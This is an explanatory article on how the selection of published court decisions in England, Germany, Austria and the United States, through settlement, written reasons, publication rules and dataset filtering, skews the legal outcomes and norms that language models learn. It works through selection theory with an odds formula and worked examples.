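# How the selection of published court decisions biases legal reasoning in language models

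## How a court decision becomes training text

A court decision is a judge's ruling on a dispute. The judge may write down the reasons or only announce the result, and a published decision is one whose text the public can read. Lawyers have worked from collections of published decisions for centuries, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now learn from many of the same collections. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, called the training corpus. A good part of the legal text in it is published decisions, and the rest includes statutes, textbooks and online writing about law.

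Published decisions are a small share of what courts decide, and they are not a random sample. This creates a selection effect, which is a difference between a sample and the whole caused by how the sample was chosen. In *How Should We Study District Judge Decision-Making?* (2009), Kim, Schlanger and colleagues warned researchers about three gaps in the record of US federal trial courts: the cases that judges decide differ from the cases that people file, decisions with written opinions differ from all decisions, and published opinions differ from all opinions. Training a language model adds several more selection steps.

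### Most disputes leave no reasons behind

In an invented dispute in England, a builder wants £6,000 for a new bathroom, and the homeowner refuses to pay because the tiles are coming loose.

Most conflicts that could become lawsuits never reach a court, because people put up with them or settle them privately, as Degenshein and Leslie (2025) point out in *Using court documents as data*. They add that cases with long files typically involve at least one party with ample resources. The parties therefore make the first selection, and money strongly influences it.

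Suppose the builder files a claim in the county court, which handles ordinary civil disputes in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counts 1,938,000 county court claims in 2025, against 279,000 defended claims and 54,000 trials. Some of the trials belong to claims from earlier years, so these figures don't give the exact share of claims that reach each stage. If the homeowner does not respond, the builder can ask for a default judgment, which the court gives without a judge looking at the tiles. Default judgments made up 93% of the 1.2 million judgments in 2025, and the Law Gazette reported 94% for April to June 2026.

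If the homeowner defends the claim, the builder may withdraw it, or the two may settle. Mediation is becoming a standard step for claims up to £10,000, and a successful mediation ends in an agreement, with no ruling on who was right.

American federal courts show the same narrowing. Federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Of these, 60,674 ended without court action and 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial. The share reaching trial was 4.3% in 1990.

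That leaves many cases in which a judge made rulings but held no trial. Kim and colleagues stress how much these smaller rulings matter. A judge who refuses to make one side hand over its documents has not decided the case, but has changed each side's odds of winning and therefore the amount for which they will settle. Such a ruling is usually recorded as a line on the docket, which U.S. Courts' *Docket* defines as a log of each case's complete history in brief chronological entries. Dockets are the nearest thing to a full record because they include settled and abandoned cases, but a reader learns almost nothing about law from an entry such as "motion denied."

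### Who writes the reasons

If the bathroom case goes to a hearing, the judge listens to both sides for an hour or two, then announces the decision aloud and explains it on the spot. Lawyers call this an ex tempore judgment, and no text of it exists unless somebody has it transcribed.

Trial judges in the United States also explain few of their rulings in writing. Kim and colleagues cite a 2003 sample by Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker in which 3% of judicial actions came with an opinion. Even without purely administrative orders, the share was under 20%. Kim and colleagues think it plausible, but do not prove, that judges write more often when a party can appeal the ruling. An order dismissing a lawsuit ends it, and the loser can appeal, but an order letting the lawsuit continue usually cannot be appealed immediately. If they are right, the written record contains too many dismissals and too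 few orders letting lawsuits continue, even before anyone chooses what to publish.

German and Austrian law specify when a court may omit or shorten its written reasons. The German Code of Civil Procedure, in the English version from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, lets a court treat the claimant's account of the facts as admitted when the defendant does not appear, and decide without a hearing when the defendant never announces a defence. A Bavarian rule, in Gesetze Bayern's *Urteile in abgekürzter Form*, has the court write the short form of such a judgment on the claim document or an attached sheet. A German reform bill of the 1970s, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Vereinfachung und Beschleunigung gerichtlicher Verfahren*, refers to judgments that need no facts or reasons because the parties have waived them. In Austria, under the provision in JUSLINE's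 *§ 417a ZPO*, if the judge announced the judgment before both parties and neither gives notice of appeal in time, the judge may limit the written reasons to what later courts need to determine what the judgment settled.

These ways of saving time are sensible, because a judge with a full caseload should not spend an afternoon writing for two parties who have accepted the result. But they also mean that contested, appealable cases produce long texts, while cases that end without dispute produce short texts or none.

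### Release, precedent and the word "unpublished"

A written judgment still has to be published. In England and Wales the main free outlet is Find Case Law, a database run by the National Archives. Its *Courts and coverage* page says the database does not routinely receive judgments from the county courts, the Crown Courts (which try serious crimes) or the magistrates' courts (which deal with minor ones). Judges in the county courts and Crown Courts may choose to release selected judgments. The builder's case would almost certainly stop at this stage. Coverage of the higher courts is better but incomplete. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, a long-established publisher of English cases, reviewed the database's first full year. About one in five of the listed judgments that might be expected there were missing, Local Government Lawyer reported. The civil division of the Court of Appeal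 had the best record.

In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it. US appeals courts mark only some of their decisions as binding in this way and label the rest "unpublished". *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2021) found that more than 87% of federal appeals over five years ended in unpublished decisions. These are typically short, and some consist of one sentence. Until 2006, many appeals courts did not let lawyers cite them.

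An "unpublished" decision in this sense may be perfectly easy to find online, or it may not. Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018), in *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, insist on keeping the two matters apart, and sort appeals court decisions into four groups:

- decisions that bind later courts
- decisions on the substance of the case that do not bind, but that a lawyer can find in Westlaw or Lexis, the two big commercial databases
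- decisions on the substance that do not bind and that neither database makes searchable
- dismissals on procedural grounds, such as an unpaid fee, which often leave a single line on the docket

Kagan and colleagues found the third group by accident. For a study of deportation appeals, they took cases from PACER, the federal courts' electronic docket system, and then looked for the same decisions in the commercial databases. Lexis lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, the largest appeals court, and Westlaw had almost none of the decisions missing from Lexis. PACER showed that the decisions existed, but many of the documents were open only to the parties, and the system had no way to search the text of the others. The researchers warn against assuming that other areas of law look the same, and immigration may well be an extreme case.

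In civil-law countries such as Germany and Austria, legal reasoning starts from legislation. Under section 325 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a judgment takes effect for and against the parties and their successors. It generally binds nobody else, though rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court are the main exception. In practice lower courts mostly follow higher ones, because a judge who departs from them can expect a reversal. A common-law lawyer needs the text of the binding decision, so publishers have long had a reason to print it in full. A German lawyer often begins instead with a commentary, a book that goes through a statute section by section and summarizes the case law under each. A model may therefore learn about a German court's ruling mostly through a commentator's summary, if the corpus includes the commentary at all.

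### Why the top courts dominate

Appealed disputes are the ones that mattered enough for someone to pay for a second round. Appeals judges spend more time on law than on facts, and they nearly always write something. Of the 24,318 decisions on the merits that U.S. Courts counted by type for the year to September 2025, only 1,169 (under 5%) came without comment. By contrast, 3% of trial court actions came with an opinion.

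Senior courts' advantage grows after their decisions are released. Databases cover these courts first, later judges quote their decisions, professors write articles about them, journalists report them, and students post summaries. The US Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), and a well-known one may appear in thousands of documents. The 54,000 county court trials of 2025 will have left hardly any public text.

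### From database to model

Some countries require courts to remove names before releasing a judgment. German court staff replace names and other identifying details. They call this anonymisation, though pseudonymisation is more exact because the case can still be identified in the court's own files. English civil judgments mostly keep the parties' names.

Research groups, companies or volunteers then collect the texts into datasets. They take what they can download in bulk, in a usable format and under an acceptable licence. Price also matters. According to Degenshein and Leslie, commercial databases require a subscription, PACER charges by the page, and some state and local records require a trip to the courthouse. Clean text on a free website will therefore end up in a dataset long before a box of scanned orders does.

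The model's developer makes the last choices. Developers usually remove duplicate pages, very short pages, and pages that look like boilerplate, and many also discard text that a program scores as low quality. A two-line order dismissing a claim is short and closely resembles other such orders, so it is a good candidate for removal. Developers can also sample some sources more heavily than others. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about these choices.

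Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the model's predictions follow the frequencies in the corpus. If 70 of every 100 otherwise similar passages continue with "the claim succeeds", the best prediction for that corpus gives this continuation a probability of 70%, even if the success rate in court is different.

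A passage repeated in the training data influences the model more, because training adjusts the model towards it each time it occurs. Removing duplicates only partly reduces this effect, since it catches copied pages more reliably than quotations and paraphrases. A famous appeal retold in many textbooks therefore still has more influence than one retold less often.

In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, often answers that people have written or rated, so that it follows instructions and answers questions helpfully. Fine-tuning can correct an error learned in pretraining if the people writing or rating the answers recognize it. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, which helps with recent cases but not with judgments that are not online.

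This evidence shows what text was available to learn from. Researchers have measured the gaps in that text far more than they have tested how the gaps affect a model's legal answers. Other text can fill a gap. For example, the Ministry of Justice's figure on default judgments is on a public web page, where a model may well have learned it.

### Skew in outcomes and skew in norms

One way a one-sided collection can mislead is by giving a wrong picture of who wins, how often, and with what remedy. Reasoned judgments describe cases where both sides have evidence and arguments, and plenty of defendants win. If a homeowner asks a chatbot how a builder's claim for an unpaid bill usually ends, a model that learned mainly from those judgments could reply that such claims succeed about half the time. That would get the base rate (how often an outcome occurs among all cases of a kind) wrong, because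 the most common ending in the county court is a default judgment for the claimant.

Skew in norms is a mistaken view of what the rules are or how courts ordinarily apply them. Suppose the law let a homeowner deduct the cost of repairs only after giving the builder a fair chance to fix the fault, and county court judges routinely accepted a text message as enough. None of those rulings is published. The only published decision comes from an appeal over an office block, where the judges said the owner should have sent formal written notice. A model that learned the rule from that appeal could tell the homeowner that the text message doesn't count, and cite a real case as support.

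Kim and colleagues accept published opinions as a source for how formal doctrine has developed, but not for what drives results. Kagan and colleagues are more cautious about norms. They argue that a lawyer who knows only the binding decisions can tell a client what the doctrine is, but that judges may behave differently in the many cases that set no precedent. Skewed norms are also harder to correct than skewed base rates. A good table of court statistics can correct a base rate, but nobody keeps a table of how county court judges treat text messages.

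## What selection theory predicts

When courts publish wins and losses at different rates, published decisions misrepresent how often each side wins. This difference in rates matters much more than the total number of published decisions.

### The odds formula

Suppose a country's courts decide 1,000 claims of one kind in a year, and claimants win 300 and lose 700. If the courts publish 10% of the wins and 3% of the losses, the published decisions include 30 wins and 21 losses. Claimants therefore won 59% of the published cases, compared with 30% of all cases.

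The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of wins divided by the number of losses. A 30% win rate is odds of 300 to 700, or 0.43. If there are W wins and L losses, and courts publish them at rates p and q, the published set holds W × p wins and L × q losses. Its odds are (W × p) ÷ (L × q), which is the same as (W ÷ L) × (p ÷ q). In words:

published odds = true odds × (publication rate for wins ÷ publication rate for losses)

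In the example, 0.43 × (10 ÷ 3) gives odds of 1.43, and odds of 1.43 are a win rate of 59%. Only the ratio of the two rates appears in the formula, so the same 1,000 decisions can produce these results:

| Share of wins published | Share of losses published | Published set | Win rate a reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 30 wins, 21 losses | 59% |
| 100% | 30% | 300 wins, 210 losses | 59% |
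| 3% | 3% | 9 wins, 21 losses | 30% |
| 3% | 10% | 9 wins, 70 losses | 11% |

Courts that publish half of their decisions can mislead a reader as much as courts that publish 5%, because skew depends on the ratio between the rates at which they publish wins and losses. Equal rates produce no skew, however few decisions the courts publish. A very small collection will still differ from the full set of decisions by chance, since ten randomly chosen decisions could easily include one win or five. Unlike skew, this error has no fixed direction and shrinks as the collection grows.

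A publication rate close to 100% does limit the bias. If courts publish 950 of the 1,000 decisions, the published win rate is between 26% (if all 50 unpublished decisions are wins) and 32% (if all 50 are losses).

When a decision has to pass several selection steps, the selection ratios multiply. Suppose judges are 1.5 times as likely to write reasons for a win as for a loss, courts are 1.5 times as likely to release a win with written reasons as a loss with written reasons, and dataset builders are 1.5 times as likely to include a released win as a released loss. Together, these modest preferences multiply the odds of a win by about 3.4, so a 30% win rate among all decisions becomes 59% in the dataset. Steps can also favor opposite outcomes and partly cancel out.

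The formula also covers skew in norms, because "win" can stand for any yes-or-no feature of a decision, such as whether the judge accepted the homeowner's text message about the loose tiles as enough notice to the builder. Suppose judges accept a text message as notice in 900 rulings and reject it in 100, and courts publish 1% of the acceptances and 20% of the rejections. The published set then has 9 acceptances and 20 rejections, so a reader would conclude that a text message usually fails, although judges accept it 90% of the time.

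Published decisions alone are not enough to work out the ratio, because a published win rate of 59% is compatible with almost any true rate. A correction needs outside information, such as docket counts or court statistics. The formula also describes only the collection, so measuring how much of the skew a model absorbs requires experiments.

### Why the cases that reach a judge are unusual

The 1,000 decisions in the example are already a selected group, because most disputes end before any judge decides them. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), the best-known account of this step, argues that people settle the clear cases and fight over the close ones, which pulls the claimants' win rate at trial towards 50%, whatever the legal standard.

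Their model places every dispute on a line. In the bathroom case, the line could measure the quality of the builder's work. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the builder wins if the work is above it and loses if the work is below it. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the quality of the work with its own error and uses that estimate to work out the builder's chance of winning.

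The builder and the homeowner go to trial only if no settlement suits both. That happens when the builder's estimate of his chance of winning exceeds the homeowner's estimate of it by more than (C − S) ÷ J, where C is their combined trial costs, S is their combined settlement costs, and J is the sum in dispute. If £6,000 is at stake and each side would spend £900 on a trial or £150 on settling, the threshold is £1,500 ÷ £6,000, or 25 percentage points.

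Suppose the builder thinks the work is exactly at the standard, so he gives himself a 50% chance of winning. The homeowner's estimate of the work's quality is one standard deviation (a typical-sized error) lower, so the homeowner gives the builder a 16% chance. The builder will not accept less than £2,250, which is his expected £3,000 minus the £750 he saves by settling. The homeowner will not pay more than £1,710, which is an expected loss of £960 plus the same saving. They go to trial because the builder's minimum is higher than the homeowner's maximum.

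Now suppose the work is plainly good. The homeowner puts it two standard deviations above the standard and the builder three. They disagree about the work as much as before, but their estimates of the builder's chances are 98% and 99.9%. The builder would take about £5,250 and the homeowner would pay up to about £6,600, so they settle. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), work through the same arithmetic for a hopeless claim. They find that a disagreement that puts the parties' estimates 34 percentage points apart at the standard puts them only about 2 points apart far from it.

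Trials therefore come mostly from disputes near the standard, where about as many cases fall on one side as the other. As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, nearly all disputes settle, and the claimants' win rate in the few remaining trials approaches 50%.

Priest and Klein supported this with simulations and graphs. Lee and Klerman proved the 50% limit in 2016 in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, which checks six claims from the original article separately. The limit holds for almost any spread of disputes along the line. The looser claim, that the win rate at trial is always closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial, holds when the parties predict outcomes very accurately, but only sometimes when they don't. Schweizer's *Litigated Cases* uses a simpler model with a fixed set of possible cases, in which the 50% rate appears only if defendants' degrees of fault are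 spread evenly.

The model depends on several strong assumptions. The two sides' errors must be independent and of the same typical size. Both sides must be risk-neutral and have the same amount at stake. They must also settle whenever some sum is acceptable to both, though real negotiators sometimes bluff and end up in court.

Priest and Klein also considered cases in which one side has more at stake. A surgeon who loses a malpractice trial pays damages and may also lose patients. She will offer a generous settlement when she might lose and go to trial mainly when she expects to win, so the theory predicts that patients will win fewer than half of trials. The evidence is thin. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Kessler and colleagues in which claimants' win rate was 3.8% lower where the defendant had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

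The reply from private information is more fundamental because it drops the assumption that both sides are equally uncertain. Suppose the surgeon knows whether she made a mistake, and the patient can only guess. The patient makes a single take-it-or-leave-it settlement demand. Surgeons who made a mistake tend to pay, and careful surgeons tend to refuse, so the patient usually loses at trial. If the claimant has the better information, the claimant usually wins instead. Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate at trial is possible under this kind of model. Unequal stakes and private information both predict a low win rate for patients in malpractice trials, so that rate can't show which explanation is right.

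The 50% figure also rests on an overestimate of how many cases settle. Priest and Klein inferred that 99% of American cases settled because about 1% reached trial, but judges end many cases by ruling on a motion. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate closer to two-thirds in the United States and often at 20% or lower elsewhere. Courts are therefore far from the near-total settlement at which the 50% result holds. Nearly all the studies that check whether claimants win half of trials find that they don't, though Waldfogel found rates very close to 50% in the types of case where only about one in ten reached trial.

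The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has held up well. Studdert and Mello had experts review malpractice files and judge whether a medical error had occurred, in what Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test. Of the claims with an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. The odds of an error among tried claims are therefore 10 ÷ 23, or 0.43, times the odds among all claims. If half of all claims involved an error, about 30% of tried claims would.

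Selection went the other way in thirteenth-century England. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Klerman found that juries convicted in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had. In a set of New York City cases, however, settlements and trial awards had almost the same average value and distribution, which suggests little or no selection. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that tried cases will differ from settled ones, but it gives no standard correction for every kind of case.

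The biases from settlement and publication can even offset each other. Suppose that claimants deserve to win 8,000 of 10,000 disputes, and that 10% of these strong claims and 40% of the weak ones reach judgment. That leaves 800 wins and 800 losses. If courts then publish 10% of wins and 3% of losses, a reader sees 80 wins and 24 losses, a win rate of 77%, which happens to be close to the true 80%.

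### Two reversal rates

Some courts, such as the US Supreme Court, choose their own cases. The justices pick a small number from thousands of petitions, looking for cases that are hard, important or wrongly decided. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (Kastellec and Lax, 2008) reports that over the twentieth century the Supreme Court reversed in around 60% of the cases it heard, while the federal appeals courts reversed in roughly 30% of their published decisions.

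Kastellec and Lax think Supreme Court justices probably reverse more often than appeals judges because the justices pick cases in order to reverse them, while appeals judges must also hear routine appeals. They consider this more likely than the justices being harder to please. By the formula's rough estimate, the reversal rate would rise from 30% to 60% if the justices were only 3.5 times as likely to accept a case that deserves reversal as one that doesn't.

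Kastellec and Lax then asked whether this choice also distorts what researchers infer about legal rules. They used cases about police searches and simulated a Supreme Court whose preferences they set, including how much each fact counted. The simulated court picked cases by various strategies, and the researchers applied the usual statistical methods to those cases. They compared the results with the preferences they had set and found moderate to severe errors in which facts seemed to matter and by how much.

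Kastellec and Lax also found what looks like the same problem in published research. Klein and Hume had estimated the weight of each fact from Supreme Court decisions, used the weights to predict how that court would rule in ordinary appeals, and counted an appeals court as disobedient if it ruled differently. They classified 21% of the appeals decisions as disobedient, including 61% of rulings against the police but only 14% of rulings for them. In 42% of the disobedient decisions, the judges seemed to have defied the Supreme Court to reach a result that went against their own political leaning, which no theory of judging would predict. Kastellec and Lax accept that measurement error may play a part, but they mostly blame case selection, since weights learned from the Supreme Court's unusual cases gave wrong predictions for ordinary ones. Klein and Hume's model was a simple formula with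 a list of facts, so the parallel with language models is only suggestive.

A reversal rate for appealed judgments is easily mistaken for a rate for all judgments. In March 2025 the German newspaper WELT ranked regional courts by how often the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, had overturned their criminal judgments in 2024. Bayreuth, in Bavaria, came first with 100%. The economic research institute RWI named the ranking its bad statistic of the month. RWI's *Deutscher Meister im Fehlurteil?* (2025) restates the claim as the BGH overturning 100% of the court's judgments, then points out that the figure covers only judgments appealed to the BGH. Bayreuth had four of these, the fewest of any regional court, and WELT did not give the total number of judgments for any court. If Bayreuth had issued 80 criminal judgments (an invented number),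 the BGH would have overturned 5% of them.

That correction is right, but the press release is careless elsewhere. The WELT article, reprinted in the law firm Luther's press digest, *Medienspiegel* (2025), reports that all the appeals succeeded, but also that there were only four and that they probably mean little. RWI explains the four cases as a rare kind of appeal that skips a level of court. However, *Aufhebung von Strafurteilen in Bayern*, the Bavarian justice ministry's answer to a parliamentary question from Dierkes (2025), states that an appeal to the BGH is the only one available for serious crimes tried first in a regional court. RWI gives Hanover 40 successful appeals out of 143, but Luther's reprint lists 74 decided appeals, and 21 successes out of 74 gives the 28.38% that WELT reported.

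A "successful" appeal may change only part of a judgment. The BGH's *Beschluss vom 19.03.2024* (2024) set aside a Bayreuth defendant's sentence but kept the findings of fact behind it, and WELT's rates include partial successes like this. The same ministry reports that 27,960 judgments of Bavaria's local criminal courts became final in 2024 without any appeal. Reversals get into newspapers, while few people write about judgments that everyone accepts. A language model may have been trained on the careful version of the Bayreuth story, the exaggerated one, or both.

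### How legal rules determine what becomes data

The examples so far involve choices by parties who settled, justices who picked a case, or a newspaper that reported a number. In *Law as a Lamppost*, Freilich (2025) argues that much of the selection happens without anyone choosing it. The title refers to the joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is. She argues that rules made for reasons unrelated to information determine which parts of legal life leave public records that people can collect in bulk.

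Her clearest example is the right to a jury. An American judge who decides a case without a jury often writes an opinion with factual findings and reasons, while a jury usually announces only who won. In federal civil cases, the Constitution generally gives a right to a jury when the claimant wants money but not when the claimant wants an order such as an injunction. In a survey of state court trials from 2005 that Freilich cites, juries decided 98.7% of medical malpractice trials and only 3.5% of mortgage foreclosure trials. A foreclosure trial was therefore about 74 times as likely as a malpractice trial to end with a judge's decision. Jury cases still produce some written rulings, on motions and on appeal, so the gap in available text is probably smaller.

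Rules on jurisdiction have a similar effect. Whether an American dispute belongs in federal or state court depends on matters such as whether the parties come from different states. Google Scholar covers all the federal trial courts but not the lower courts of every state, so people may be able to find the result of one contract dispute but not of another that is nearly identical. The same happens outside the courts. Contracts are mostly private, but US securities law makes larger companies file important ones publicly, and developers have trained contract software on those filings. They are mainly loans, share purchases and executives' employment agreements, which are a poor guide to a plumber's contract or a flat lease. Leases are rarely public, and many states require no public record of an eviction unless the landlord needs a court's help. One study found 3.6 million eviction cases a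 year in court records and estimated that those records missed about a million.

In terms of the odds formula, Freilich's argument is that legal rules set many of the publication rates, which can differ enormously between areas of law. This makes the bias harder to notice, because each court may be following its own rules perfectly. She demonstrates the mechanism with case studies but does not measure how much worse any particular AI system performs because of it.

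### The objection that published decisions are the law

A lawyer might reply that this selection matters little, because published decisions contain the law and unpublished ones only apply it to new facts. A student learns negligence from a few dozen leading cases, and nobody thinks she needs a random sample of car accidents.

In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) explain why scholars neglect the US federal trial courts. Those courts' decisions set no precedents, most come without written opinions, and a large share of the lawsuits filed there have no possible merit and are "really just noise in the data".

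The objection is largely right about learning binding rules in a common-law country. If a model needs to know which test a US appeals court applies to police searches, that court's binding decisions state it, and the many decisions the court marks as non-binding would mostly repeat it. Selection doesn't distort such a rule if the model learns the wording. But it can distort a rule inferred from case outcomes, as Kastellec and Lax's simulations showed for the weight of facts. A language model probably learns rules in both ways.

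A homeowner deciding whether to accept a £4,000 offer needs to know how often such claims succeed. Under the odds formula, even perfect knowledge of the leading cases does not supply that number, and those cases may be misleading because many of the easy disputes settle. A model that has read mostly close cases could treat a clear case as doubtful.

The objection also fails for ordinary practice, because binding rules often leave the decision to the trial judge. Epstein and colleagues give as examples whether to believe a witness, whether to admit a piece of evidence, and what sentence to give within the range set by Congress. Appeals courts can review such choices only in limited ways, so their opinions show the outer limits but not where most judges end up within them. The text message in the bathroom dispute is the same kind of problem. Epstein and colleagues study the federal trial courts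 partly for this reason and partly because these courts decide 6.9 times as many cases as the appeals courts.

The objection's premise does not hold in a country without binding precedent. A German judgment generally binds only the parties, whether or not it is published. The objection still has some force for the BGH, because lower courts mostly follow its decisions, but much less for a court like Bayreuth. Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's official legal database, lists 15 decisions of that court from 2020. They have no more legal authority than the court's unpublished judgments from that year.

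## How many decisions are published in five countries

Bavaria, whose database lists those 15 Bayreuth decisions, publishes a larger share of its judgments than any other German state. Its rate for 2023 and 2024 was 5.6%.

A publication rate is the share of a court's decisions of a given type and year that are published. The published decisions are usually easy to count in a database. The total is harder to find because some courts don't know how many decisions they make, and researchers who work it out themselves count different things, such as judgments, numbered cases, or appeals decided on the merits. A German rate of 3.5% and an American rate of 73% therefore don't show that American courts are twenty times as open.

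### Germany

No general statute requires German courts to publish their decisions. Their duty to publish comes from a series of court rulings, summarised in *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026) by the Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, a working group of Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners.

In 1997 Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, held that courts must publish the decisions that are worth publishing. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what their rights are and roughly how a lawsuit would go, and that the public can't criticise case law it can't read. Whether a decision is worth publishing depends on the interest of possible readers, so it may qualify even if the judge found the answer obvious. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in 2015 that the duty also covers lower courts. Court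 administrators are supposed to add decisions of clear public interest that the judges left out.

In practice judges choose which decisions to publish, and they publish few. Most state ministries believe that judicial independence leaves them no room to set rules. In *Rechtsstaat stärken*, King (2026), a member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government whether it had any guidelines for raising the number of published judgments, and it had none. The government added that the public usually has no interest in decisions without reasons or in decisions that follow rulings already in the database, and that publishing many of them would make the important ones harder to find.

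Courts elsewhere in Germany gave Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit similar explanations. Many said they lack the staff to remove names and prepare texts. Others said first-instance decisions are routine, come from mass litigation, or apply law that the highest courts have already settled. Some also argued that readers can work out what the lower court decided from the ruling on appeal. Cases that nobody appeals have no such ruling, and the Bavarian figures show tens of thousands of them a year in that state's local criminal courts.

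The other explanations make sense for a lawyer looking for new law, but they build a selection effect into the publication rule. A judge who accepts the homeowner's text message, as other judges always do, has no reason to publish, while a judge who rejects it may well have one. Published decisions can therefore be skewed even when every judge follows the rule.

The other way decisions enter the databases is by request. In 2017 the BGH ruled that courts may give outsiders anonymised copies of civil decisions, even ones the court did not consider worth publishing, because a request is normally evidence of public interest. But in 2018 it ruled that outsiders who request criminal decisions must show a legitimate interest. Some states put every requested decision in their database, and in some of them requests are the main reason decisions are published. People can only request decisions they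 have heard of, which favours cases reported by newspapers, law firm newsletters or campaign groups.

Bitkom's *Open Data in der Justiz*, a 2026 position paper from the association of Germany's digital companies, gives publication rates for 2023 and 2024 of 3.5% for civil and administrative courts together and 1.3% for civil cases in the regional courts. Bitkom wants a law requiring every court to publish every decision that ends a case, and its members include companies that would build products on the data. Bitkom cites the SWR Data Lab for both rates. The lab, the data team of a public broadcaster in south-western Germany, measured how many state court judgments were in the state-run databases.

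The SWR team counted judgments, according to Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, but Bitkom describes the figures as covering "decisions", a wider term in German law that includes orders. Some branches of the German courts finish a large part of their cases by order, so the published share of judgments can be quite different from the published share of decisions. The SWR count also leaves out the criminal, labour and tax courts, as well as the local courts, which hear small civil claims and minor criminal cases. It therefore covers only a middle band of the court system and omits the courts that most people are likely to deal with.

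Publication rates within that band vary widely. The higher regional courts, which hear civil appeals, published 8.2% of their judgments, and the higher administrative courts published 67.3%. At least one first-instance court published nothing, and another published 25.7% of its judgments. A higher administrative court's judgment was about fifty times as likely to be published as a regional court's civil judgment.

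King lists the counts for Berlin, which allow a closer look. The rates in this table follow from his counts.

| Berlin court, 2023 and 2024 | Judgments | Published | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional court, civil cases | 12,537 | 106 | 0.8% |
| Court of appeal for civil cases | 1,159 | 100 | 8.6% |
| Administrative court | 7,038 | 393 | 5.6% |
| Higher administrative court | 301 | 136 | 45.2% |
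| All four | 21,035 | 735 | 3.5% |

King's text gives 0.6% for the regional court. That looks like a slip, because 106 out of 12,537 is 0.8%, and his total of 3.5% is correct only if the count is 106. He gives the figures in the introduction to his question and credits them to SWR's research. The government replied that it was aware of the scale of publication, but neither confirmed nor corrected the numbers. King's 3.5% is for Berlin alone, while Bitkom's 3.5% is for the whole country. Both may be right, since state rates range from 1.5% in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6% in Bavaria, but anyone who quotes the number should say which one they mean.

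The table also shows that a collection can misrepresent a court system without any bias about who wins. The two administrative courts delivered 35% of all judgments but 72% of the published ones, and the two appeal-level courts delivered 7% of all judgments but 32% of the published ones. Someone who knew Berlin's courts only from the database would think that judges there spend most of their time on disputes with public authorities, and that about one case in three is an appeal.

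The legal scholar Hamann compiled four older estimates of the share of decisions that German courts publish: 0.25% in 1971, 0.24% in 1987, 0.34% in 2000 and 0.53% in 2017. Different people made the first three, and Hamann calculated the last from the official statistical yearbook and a search of juris, a commercial legal database. Bitkom cites his 2021 article, which covers the ordinary (civil and criminal) courts, as evidence that the order of magnitude has hardly changed since the 1970s. The rate stayed below 1% in all four estimates, but it roughly doubled between 1971 and 2017. The 2017 figure is still far below SWR's 3.5%, most likely because the SWR count includes the administrative courts, which publish more, and leaves out the local courts, which publish very little.

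The highest federal courts publish nearly all of their reasoned decisions, which are the ones a language model could learn legal reasoning from. They leave out orders that close a withdrawn case, rulings on legal aid or the value of a dispute, and the few texts that are secret or that make no sense once the names are removed.

North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, had 210,406 decisions online on 23 February 2026 and adds 8,000 to 9,000 a year. According to a paper for the state parliament, 116,299 of the decisions online are judgments, but nobody knows what percentage of its judgments the state currently publishes (Landtag NRW, 2026).

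Several states are trying to publish more. Bavaria began a project in May 2026 to release 50,000 decisions over the coming years, using software that helps to remove names. The federal justice ministry is considering whether to propose a legal duty to publish, which a reform commission on civil procedure has already recommended. How Bavaria picks the 50,000 decisions matters more for the skew than how many it releases. If judges still pick the ones they find worth publishing, the collection will grow, but the ratio of unusual to routine decisions will stay roughly the same. Releasing every decision from a few ordinary courts for a single year would better show what those courts usually do.

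### United States

In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires each federal court to run a website with the substance of all its written opinions, whether or not the court marks them as binding. Judges still control which decisions this requirement covers, because they decide whether to end an appeal with an "opinion" or with a plainer document such as a "judgment" or an order. Opinions go on the free website, but other documents may be available only through PACER.

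*Missing Decisions* (McAlister 2021) showed that many reasoned appeals decisions are missing from the commercial databases. Lawyers and scholars had assumed for years that the databases held practically all of them, and representatives of Westlaw and Lexis told McAlister that their coverage was complete. But the databases mostly collect what is on the courts' free websites and don't routinely pay PACER's fees, so if a court doesn't put a decision on its website, Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law usually don't have it.

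One of the missing decisions is Jones v. Gelb, from 2017. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in leg and arm restraints, shortly after knee surgery. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, relied on decisions from other circuits in ruling that a jury could find that the officer had acted maliciously. McAlister thinks the ruling arguably made new law for that region, but another prisoner's lawyer could not have found it in any of the three databases.

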